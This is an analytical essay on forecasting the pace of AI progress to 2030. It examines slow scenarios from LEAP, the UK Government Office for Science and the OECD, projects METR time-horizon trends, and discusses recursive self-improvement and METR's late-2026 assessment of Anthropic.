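Whether the slowest plausible pace should include a deliberate slowdown depends on who is planning. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown has to leave it out, because otherwise its baseline would assume the decision it is meant to inform. The Government Office for Science excludes British policy from its scenarios for a similar reason. A university or hospital should include a deliberate slowdown, because it does not control that decision and slower AI affects its plans whatever the cause.

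The safest practice is to state the two probabilities separately and let users combine them. If obstacles have a 5% chance of holding AI to a certain pace, and a deliberate slowdown independently has a 15% chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or about 19%. A deliberate slowdown can also end suddenly, and if chips and ideas have accumulated in the meantime, progress could then be faster than before. This is much less likely after AI has met a technical limit.

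### From 12 hours to December 2030

The pace that a planner chooses makes an enormous difference by the end of the decade. To continue a trend in time horizon, the formula is

task length = starting length × 2^(months / doubling time)

These projections start from a task length of 12 hours, METR's figure at 50% success for February 2026, and run 58 months to December 2030. If task length doubles every four months, it reaches about 278,000 hours, or some 140 years of full-time work for one person. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches about 3,700 hours, or nearly two working years. If it doubles every 14 months, it reaches about 210 hours, or five working weeks. The 14-month pace follows from Whitfill and colleagues' rule if computing power grows half as fast as it did up to 2025.

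Newer starting points are less reliable. METR's estimate of 17 hours for April 2026 was already more than its tasks could measure reliably. Naam reports that by November, Benjamin Todd estimated from Anthropic's capability index that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The last column below uses the midpoint of that range and treats it as a 50% figure.

| Doubling time | From 12 hours in February 2026 | From 17 hours in April 2026 | From 35 hours in November 2026 |
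|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 278,000 hours | 279,000 hours | 170,000 hours |
| 7 months | 3,700 hours | 4,400 hours | 4,500 hours |
| 14 months | 210 hours | 270 hours | 400 hours |

Starting from the later date nearly doubles the slow-case projection for 2030. A slowdown cannot undo progress that has already happened, so the projection written in February was out of date by November.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error in the starting length changes the result by the same factor, so the 210 hours could be anything from about 90 to 490. An error in the doubling time compounds, so a doubling time of 4.4 months instead of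 four cuts 278,000 hours to about 112,000.

The larger figures have little practical meaning. METR counts only coherent tasks that people can't easily split up, but people always divide a 140-year project among many workers. METR also had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, and relied on estimates for the rest.

Equal multiples of task length can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and 2024, so the doubling times of those years probably overstate how fast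 they were improving. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises more steeply, beyond the tasks that METR has tested.

The formula also doesn't show when AI will do a job. METR's tasks are tidier than most work, set few limits on resources and seldom penalize a single mistake, as METR acknowledges and Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph*. According to Naam, the real work on which AI succeeds 80% of the time would take a person only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google. If that length is 16 minutes in October 2026, it grows to about three hours by December 2030 with a 14-month doubling time, or about 38 hours with a seven-month one. These figures are lower than the table's partly because they require a higher success rate, but they would be more useful to an employer planning for 2030.

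### What a freeze in capability would leave

Even if AI stopped improving today, people would keep finding uses for it for years. Developers could still build better software around the same models, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest. The Government Office for Science expects gains from integrating AI into products even if progress slows greatly. It also expects barriers to adoption in all its scenarios, so use will lag behind ability whether progress is fast or slow.

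Adoption is already uneven. ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, but asking a chatbot a question is much easier than handing it a department's work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take people 16 hours, but Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that this record result would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Companies would still have to decide which work to delegate, connect AI to their records and settle who answers for its mistakes.

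A freeze might speed up some of this. Firms that have put off buying because a better model is always a few months away would have no reason to wait, and auditors and regulators could study systems that were no longer changing. But even if AI spread through workplaces in 10 years, half the time the personal computer took, offices would still be changing in 2036 after a freeze in December 2026.

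## Testing published slow scenarios

Since ikerino asked for a study of the slowest reasonable pace, several organisations have published scenarios for 2030 that include a slow case. Anyone using one as a baseline needs to know how slow it really is and whether AI has already advanced beyond it.

### The lowest option in an expert survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and forecasting tournaments, began a monthly survey of AI experts in June 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has 339 members from universities, companies and policy organisations. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported the first three rounds that November. One question gave respondents three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

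| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
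| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere a person can | Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis can also go off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | In some modern homes, they make coffee and load the dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help | They do these chores in any American home as fast as most people | They do chores and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

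In the slow scenario, AI can also resolve most customer complaints, book a family holiday and make a three-minute song that listeners in a blind test would rate as highly as a major label's 2025 release. The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how widely it is used. An ability counts only if the computing costs no more than a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same time, and if AI is typically at least as reliable as that professional.

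The institute asked respondents to forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress" at the end of 2030. It did not ask which description they thought most likely. In December 2030 it will put that choice to the panel, or to a similar one, and score the forecasts against the result. On average, the experts forecast that 28% of panelists would choose slow and 23% rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

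Four days after the paper came out, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that "slow progress" was far too fast to be the lowest option. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no description that fitted their view. Such a fast lowest option could also have pulled everyone's answers upwards, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Bouchard would have made the lowest option stagnation or only modest improvement.

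The household robots are Bouchard's best example. In December 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, a year and a half after the "slow" scenario's deadline. Metaculus set more detailed conditions for the robot than LEAP did, so the comparison is rough. But Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots, expected a general-purpose household robot to take about another decade.

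Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, replied to Bouchard that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, because the slow scenario would still be the closest of the three if AI stagnated. Murphy added that some respondents thought, contrary to Bouchard, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. The team had tested a version of the question that described current abilities, but adding text makes a survey more tiring, which can also distort the answers.

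Murphy's reply shows that the question covers every outcome, but it also means that "slow" includes everything from no progress at all to progress almost halfway to the moderate scenario. Someone planning for a plateau therefore cannot tell how much of the 28% is the probability of a plateau. Yet in their summary, Murphy and colleagues first presented the figure as the chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". That describes the slow scenario poorly, because it includes robots that load dishwashers.

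Nobody knows how much anchoring there was, because measuring it would require comparing two versions of the question. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that most respondents apparently did not find the slow scenario wildly wrong as a lower bound. Bouchard answered that the results of a single version cannot reveal its bias. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, people put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, but at 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples of rare events to guide them. Murphy considered this a special difficulty with very small probabilities. That may be right, but the discrepancy is still a good reason to test a second wording before treating the answers as a measure of what experts believe.

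### A share of votes reported as a probability

Respondents had forecast the share of the panel's votes each scenario would get, but the paper reported their answers as a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard compared this to an election in which forecasters expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote. The candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it is certainly not 55%.

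In December 2025 the forum writer titotal worked through the difference with numbers. The following example is adapted from titotal's. Suppose a respondent sees a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. The respondent also expects some panelists to judge badly. If progress is rapid, 90% of them will choose "rapid", and if it isn't, 20% will choose it anyway. The share of votes to expect is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

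A careful respondent would therefore answer 36% while believing 23%. The best answer is 36% if the institute's penalty is the square of the error, which is the rule LEAP uses. If the penalty were simply the size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely of the two cases.

If all the experts had reasoned this way, their published average answer of 23% would imply that they saw, on average, only about a 4% chance of rapid progress, since (23 − 20) / (90 − 20) is roughly 0.04. If they expected only 10% of panelists to choose "rapid" wrongly, instead of 20%, it would imply about a 16% chance, so the published figure is compatible with very different beliefs.

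Many respondents probably did not reason this way. The question and its three descriptions run to more than three pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had misread it, and others probably did too, since the paper itself had mixed up vote shares and probabilities. Presumably some of the answers are vote shares and others are probabilities, and nobody can now tell which are which.

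By 2 December the institute had corrected the paper and its announcement. In the corrected text, the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Ezra Karger, another author, defended the design on the grounds that the institute can check a forecast of the panel's vote but cannot objectively score someone's opinion about whether progress was rapid. He added that the paper's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that a flaw in one question out of 18 did not undermine the rest, and suggested that future surveys ask for both the respondent's own probability for each scenario and a forecast of the panel's vote.

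After the correction, planners can't treat LEAP's 28% as the probability of slow progress, and no adjustment can convert it into one. That figure had made the slow scenario look ready to use.

### How LEAP's slow scenario compares with December 2026

The slow scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but much of it can already be checked. It includes abilities that AI has gained by then and limits that it has not yet overcome. AI passes an item when it gains the ability or overcomes the limit.

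| Item in the slow scenario | December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs | Passed on test tasks, unclear for real jobs | METR put the time horizon at 12 hours in February, at 50% success. In October OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the company's research tasks of four to eight hours. |
| AI can write a literature review on almost any topic as well as a capable PhD student | Unclear | AI outperforms PhD-level experts on some open-ended science questions, but a reviewer also has to find the right papers and judge how far to trust them. |
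| Breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run labs | Passed in mathematics, unclear elsewhere | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Most other sciences depend on experiments, which need equipment and time. |
| AI can make a song as good as a major label's | Unclear | This takes a blind comparison with songs from 2025. A hit would not settle it, because songs also sell for other reasons. |
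| No car can drive itself everywhere a person can | Almost certainly not passed | Driverless taxis have worked only in certain places and conditions, and self-driving has improved slowly. |
| Robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes | Probably not passed | A year ago, forecasters expected a reliable household robot in 2032. |

The software item is hard to judge from METR's figure alone. An AI with a 12-hour time horizon should complete more than half of METR's eight-hour tasks, but LEAP's definition also requires it to be about as reliable as a professional. The figure is consistent with AI doing half of all jobs dependably or having an even chance of failing at any job. In the first case, a customer can give AI those jobs and hire people for the rest, but in the second, the customer has to check everything.

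For cars, the limit in the scenario is "level 5", the industry's term for a vehicle that can drive wherever and whenever a typical human driver could. In 2025, according to Murphy and colleagues, Waymo was the only company offering driverless taxi rides in the United States, and its cars were at level 4, which needs no human driver but works only under limited conditions. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), reports that Tesla's system had a 50% chance of driving for about 93 minutes without human intervention, and that this time was doubling every 20 months. If that trend has held since mid-2025, the figure is now a little under three hours, and a car that needs help that often is still far from level 5.

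The items have moved at different speeds. In mathematics AI passed the scenario's limit four years early, and in software it is near or past what the scenario describes. Household robots may well miss the deadline. Bouchard was therefore right that parts of the scenario were too fast for a lowest option, and the respondents who thought AI had already achieved it were not being absurd about other parts. By 2030 the panelists may have to weigh AI that proves major theorems against robots that cannot load a dishwasher, and two panelists who agree on every fact could still vote differently.

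### The British government's slow trajectory

The Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 so that British departments could test their policies against the same set of futures. It built five scenarios from six uncertainties, among them capability, adoption and security, and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. The scenarios follow three trajectories for capability:

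- *Progress slows.* AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In software and other fields where results are easy to check, it completes tasks that would take an experienced person "days". It has trouble with open-ended work and original ideas, and people still have to step in from time to time.
- *Progress continues.* AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. It completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer, while people set the overall direction.
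- *Progress takes off.* AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can pursue goals over any length of time.

Two of the five scenarios share the slow trajectory but describe very different societies. In "Slow Burn", AI spreads through the economy about as gradually as electricity did in the early 20th century, and defenders mostly keep up with attackers. In "Open Frontier", models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Businesses adopt AI about as fast as they adopted the internet, and criminals and hostile states misuse it widely. So a department that assumes slow progress in capability can't also assume that little will change.

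The slow trajectory also assumes that AI improves. The Office explains that the ends of its scales are not absolute limits, and that a capability score of 1 still means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". A department could therefore test a policy against all five scenarios without learning how the policy would fare if AI stayed at its 2026 level.

The Office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It regards the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which calculating probabilities does not help, and offers the scenarios as a way to find weaknesses in a policy. That is reasonable for a stress test, which can show that a policy would fail in a scenario even if no one knows how likely the scenario is. But someone deciding how much to spend on fixing the policy needs to know the likelihood too.

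People still judge how likely scenarios are when no probabilities are given. The Office describes the level of adoption in Slow Burn as the lowest plausible by 2030, but a reader cannot tell whether "plausible" means a chance of 1% or 20%. The number of scenarios doesn't indicate how likely they are either, because experts chose the original five from a shortlist of 13 for being the most diverse and informative. Departments then choose which scenarios to use, and the health department, for example, tested its policies only against the three with faster progress.

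#### A floor that moves

The Government Office for Science made an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. Annex C of the new report compares the two sets. The 2023 slow scenario was called "AI Disappoints". The Office renamed it "Slow Burn" because it now considers AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive.

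Another scenario, "AI Wild West", became Open Frontier. Its capability score fell from 3 to 1 because the scenario now describes a slowdown instead of continued progress. The scores are also relative to AI at the time of writing, and AI improved a great deal between the two sets, so a 1 from 2023 and a 1 from 2026 describe different levels of ability. A department that based its plan on the older set should reread the descriptions before carrying the scores over.

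#### How slow is "days"?

The Office gives 12 hours as the time horizon in February 2026, the same starting point as in the projections above. It is therefore possible to work out how fast task length would have to double to reach a given level by December 2030, 58 months later:

| Task length in December 2030 | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|
| 3 working days (24 hours) | 58 months |
| 5 working days (40 hours) | 33 months |
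| 10 working days (80 hours) | 21 months |
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 15 months |

If "days" means up to a working week, the slow trajectory requires a doubling time of almost three years or more. The Office cites a historical doubling time of seven months, so progress would have to slow sharply. With the 14-month doubling time used earlier as a slow case, AI could complete tasks of about 210 hours, or five working weeks. That fits the Office's description of "progress continues", its middle trajectory, which therefore includes progress at half the historical pace.

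The figures depend on the success rate, and the Office gives none for its "days". It also cautions that the trajectories are not a simple extrapolation from any one test. At a higher success rate of 80%, AI could handle tasks of about four hours in the spring of 2026. Task length would then have to double about every 17 months to reach a working week by December 2030, which is a believable slowdown.

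The higher success rate also fits the slow scenarios better. In both, progress slows only after 2028. If task length doubled every seven months until January 2028, the 12-hour tasks of February 2026 would grow to nearly three working weeks, and AI would then have to get worse to be limited to tasks of "days" in 2030. The four-hour tasks would grow to about 32 hours, or four working days.

If "days" is read at 50% success, the slow trajectory's task length already looks out of date. Todd estimated that AI could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours, or roughly four to five working days, in November 2026. If that estimate is right, AI reached the trajectory's task length five months after the Office published it as a possible outcome for 2030. AI could still fall short of the trajectory in other ways, such as how well it learns on the job.

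### The OECD's stall

Unlike the British set, the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues includes a future in which AI stops improving. In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Developers make them easier to use and people find more uses for them, but the systems still need detailed instructions and close checking. The other scenarios are "Progress Slows", "Progress Continues" and "Progress Accelerates". The paper gives no probabilities and concludes that the evidence it collected up to October 2025 was insufficient to rule out any of the four.

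Hobbs and colleagues compare the stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. They compare a slowdown to the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s once researchers had made the easy finds. Flying passenger aircraft faster was impractical because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, but nobody has identified a similar barrier for AI.

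The paper quantifies each scenario by extending METR's data. For software, it starts from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success. Its "days" must be 24-hour days rather than working days, because it treats a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. The last column below converts its mid-2030 results into working time.

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Result in the paper | In working time |
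|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | It doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours | Half a working day |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days | 6 working days |
| Progress Continues | It keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days | About 3½ working months |

The stall scenario was already out of date when the paper came out in February 2026. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for that month, well over twice the longest the scenario ever allows. Even in Progress Continues, AI would not have reached 12 hours until around the end of 2026. By November, on Todd's estimate, AI was approaching the 48 hours that Progress Slows allows for mid-2030.

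This rules out a stall in software at the 2025 level, but AI could still level off tomorrow at a higher one. A planner can still use the scenario with a later date, by assuming that the best models of December 2026 will still be the best in 2030.

Outside software, progress so far may fit the stall scenario. Hobbs and colleagues apply the same rule to driving, where one more doubling gives a ceiling of about three hours without intervention. At Tesla's rate of improvement, that doubling takes until early 2027, so a stall and a continued trend would look the same so far. A single label such as "slow" also hides differences between domains. Other doubling times in the paper range from two and a half months for science questions to six months for simulated robot arms, though they are based on less data than the one for software.

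The OECD paper also supports Bouchard's complaint about the household robots. In Progress Slows, robots mostly stay in controlled settings such as laboratories and warehouses. They move beyond these only in a variant called "Simple Robots" and in the faster scenarios. The British slow trajectory likewise limits robots to repetitive tasks in places such as factories. LEAP's lowest option therefore includes more progress in robotics than the other two slow scenarios.

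The two government-backed sets are not independent, however. The Government Office for Science lists Hamish Hobbs among its outside experts, and the two sets describe robots in the fastest scenario in almost the same words. A planner should count agreement between them as little more than one opinion.

Another slow scenario, "Plateau", comes from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*. In it, AI runs into technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. By 2026 a shortage of data is limiting progress, and American investment stalls. On the evidence described earlier, neither had happened by December 2026. The plateau could still come later, but because the scenario included intermediate dates, readers could tell before 2030 that it was not on schedule.

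### A checklist for slow scenarios

- **Date.** Find out when the authors stopped collecting evidence, and compare their starting point with what AI can do now. In a fast-moving field such as software, a few months can be enough to overtake a scenario.
- **Floor.** Check whether the set includes a future in which AI stops improving. If it doesn't, add one based on today's models.
- **Probability.** Look for a number, and read the original question to see what the number measures. If there is none, "plausible" could mean almost anything.
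- **Units.** Convert task lengths into working hours and find the success rate. Without both, "days" could describe a near-standstill or a moderate slowdown.
- **Parts.** Judge software, science and robots separately, since a scenario can be too slow for one and too fast for another.
- **Cause.** See what slows progress and when. If a deliberate slowdown is among the causes, give it a probability of its own.
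- **Early signs.** Prefer a scenario with claims about the next year or two. If it has none, write down what AI should still be unable to do a year from now if the scenario is right.

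## Setting the fast case

Progress could be slow for many reasons, but nearly every fast scenario relies on AI helping to produce better AI, which then helps even more. The speed of the scenario depends mostly on how strong this feedback is. For years forecasters had to guess its strength because the best evidence was inside the AI companies.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The first step is coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote the code themselves in its early days. From 2023 they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and by 2025 agents could write and edit whole files.

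Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor than it speeds up coding, because researchers also do other work. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, their total output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, under a standard economic formula. This estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

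The second step is *research judgement*, which forecasters often call research taste. It means choosing which ideas to try, designing the experiments and interpreting the results. No company has enough computing power to test every idea. AI with better judgement than the staff would learn more from each experiment, so progress would speed up even if the company bought no more chips.

In the last step, AI does the research itself. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimates in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred top human researchers may be behind the biggest advances in AI today. Once a company has trained an AI as good as those researchers, it could run thousands or millions of copies.

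*AI 2027* follows these steps at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, AI assistants make its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. By March 2027, superhuman coders raise that multiple to four. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and the multiple reaches 50. The scenario already includes a severe bottleneck, since a shortage of computing power for experiments limits this enormous workforce to a 50-fold speed-up.

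### What decides whether progress accelerates

Feedback alone does not produce an explosion. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, and chip progress has not run away. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback has to be. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

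a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the effect of past improvements in algorithms on the rate of new ones. It is low if researchers have already found the easy ideas. People and AI find new improvements b% faster when AI becomes 1% more capable, and AI becomes c% more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

Suppose algorithms take 12 months to double in efficiency, and the company adds no staff or chips. If the total is 1.2, the next three doublings take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. If it is 0.8, they take 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months, and progress gradually fades.

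In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, so steady growth takes ever more researchers. The fast case therefore depends on how much AI adds to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, a gain of 9% per point compounds to 2.4 times the original productivity, and a gain of 15% compounds to 4 times.

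By this rough estimate, AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026. Progress could still be faster than before, because companies keep adding computing power and weak feedback amplifies its effect, but it would slow down again if they stopped. The 9% also appears to be rising. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

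The most disputed of those reasons is computing power for experiments. If better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, a million automated researchers could make rapid progress with today's chips. If it can't, most of them would be waiting for computing power to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, research labour and computing power appeared to substitute easily for each other, but in the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they appeared to hardly substitute at all.

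AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said AI could get more from the same chips by removing subtle bugs, monitoring every experiment and stopping the hopeless ones early. Some expected a small gain and others a very large one. Small experiments would benefit most, but they can't always replace large ones, since some new algorithms work only at large scale.

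Research judgement may also be harder to automate than coding. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents still lack the creativity and judgement for open-ended research. It predicts that they will speed up narrow work, such as making models more efficient, without causing explosive progress. It leaves this open to further testing, because better training might overcome the weakness.

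### titotal's critique of the first model

The forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 came partly from a model that extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length needed for a superhuman coder. That summer titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed its code and published a long critique.

The main target was a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the probability. On this curve each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for all later doublings is finite:

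4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

Task length therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value. Another reader changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. The results depended mostly on the assumed 10%, yet the forecasters had barely justified that figure, and the first version of the model included no range of uncertainty for it.

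titotal also found that one of their arguments pointed the wrong way. The forecasters had suggested that progress was even faster than it looked because companies now release models sooner after training them. But if companies used to hold models back for longer, the older models existed well before their release dates. Progress since then has taken more time than the chart shows, so it was slower.

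Eli Lifland, who built much of the model, checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and a later version of the model treated the 10% as uncertain. He still disagreed with titotal about the general method. The forecasters defend this kind of curve by arguing that long tasks may need few skills that medium-length ones don't. A person who can manage a one-month project, for example, can probably manage a two-month project. titotal doubted this even for people, and more so for AI, which has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

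The critique shows that the original model only weakly supported a date in 2027, but not that the date was wrong. The forecasters have since replaced the model.

### Five forecasts in 20 months

The team has changed its main milestone twice, so its dates are easy to misread. An *automated coder* is AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give it up. A *superhuman AI researcher* is so useful for research that the company would rather lay off its entire research staff. That also takes judgement, so it should arrive later. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

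| Forecast | Milestone | Medians |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030 |
| April 2025 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| December 2025 (as restated in January 2026) | Top-expert-dominating AI | Kokotajlo end of 2030, Lifland 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
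| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 for every author, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

By December 2025, the team had built a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), that predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Events had also moved more slowly than the scenario, as Kokotajlo acknowledged in a post quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*.

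In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shifted its forecasts to earlier dates. New models had kept METR's time horizon growing quickly, and METR's revised tests showed a faster trend than the old ones. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder, at 80% success, from three years to one. Sales also supported the earlier dates, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

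**The forecast changed little in August 2026.** The team wanted to rely less on time horizons, partly because people disagreed so strongly about the kind of curve that titotal had criticised. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to estimate when coding would be automated, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. A simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the method predicts an automated coder in May 2028.

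The date depends heavily on the inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 with the five-month doubling time gives May 2029.

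In the latest revision, from November 2026, Lifland moved the median for a superhuman AI researcher from around 2030 to 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. The new median is more than two years earlier than Lifland's August median for automated coding, an easier milestone.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and why, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

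The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three unreleased ones that had finished training between July and October. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR estimates that the pace of progress doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the period of comparison.

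The unreleased models matter because outsiders cannot see them. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because METR included newer models.

METR ruled out training compute as a cause of the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, but called that figure very uncertain and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant and was not yet doing research independently.

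The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, people using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the staff had answered quickly and because individual productivity differs from the company's rate of progress. For example, a researcher who finishes the code in an hour may still have to wait a week for the experiment.

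METR also gave two reasons why its main figure might be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI improves fastest on those. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison.

#### One company's data

When METR includes other developers' models, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. OpenAI also reports faster progress in 2026 but attributes it mostly to long-running research and investment in computing power. The data are therefore better evidence that Anthropic sped up than that AI is doubling the pace of the whole industry.

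The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning behind the 80%. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and METR kept only the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the report's findings depended on it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball of OpenAI, describes the doubts of two researchers at competing companies, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. The sceptics objected to the lack of rigour that the redactions caused, or thought that rapidly growing spending on computing power was driving Anthropic's progress. Naam called the redactions irresponsible.

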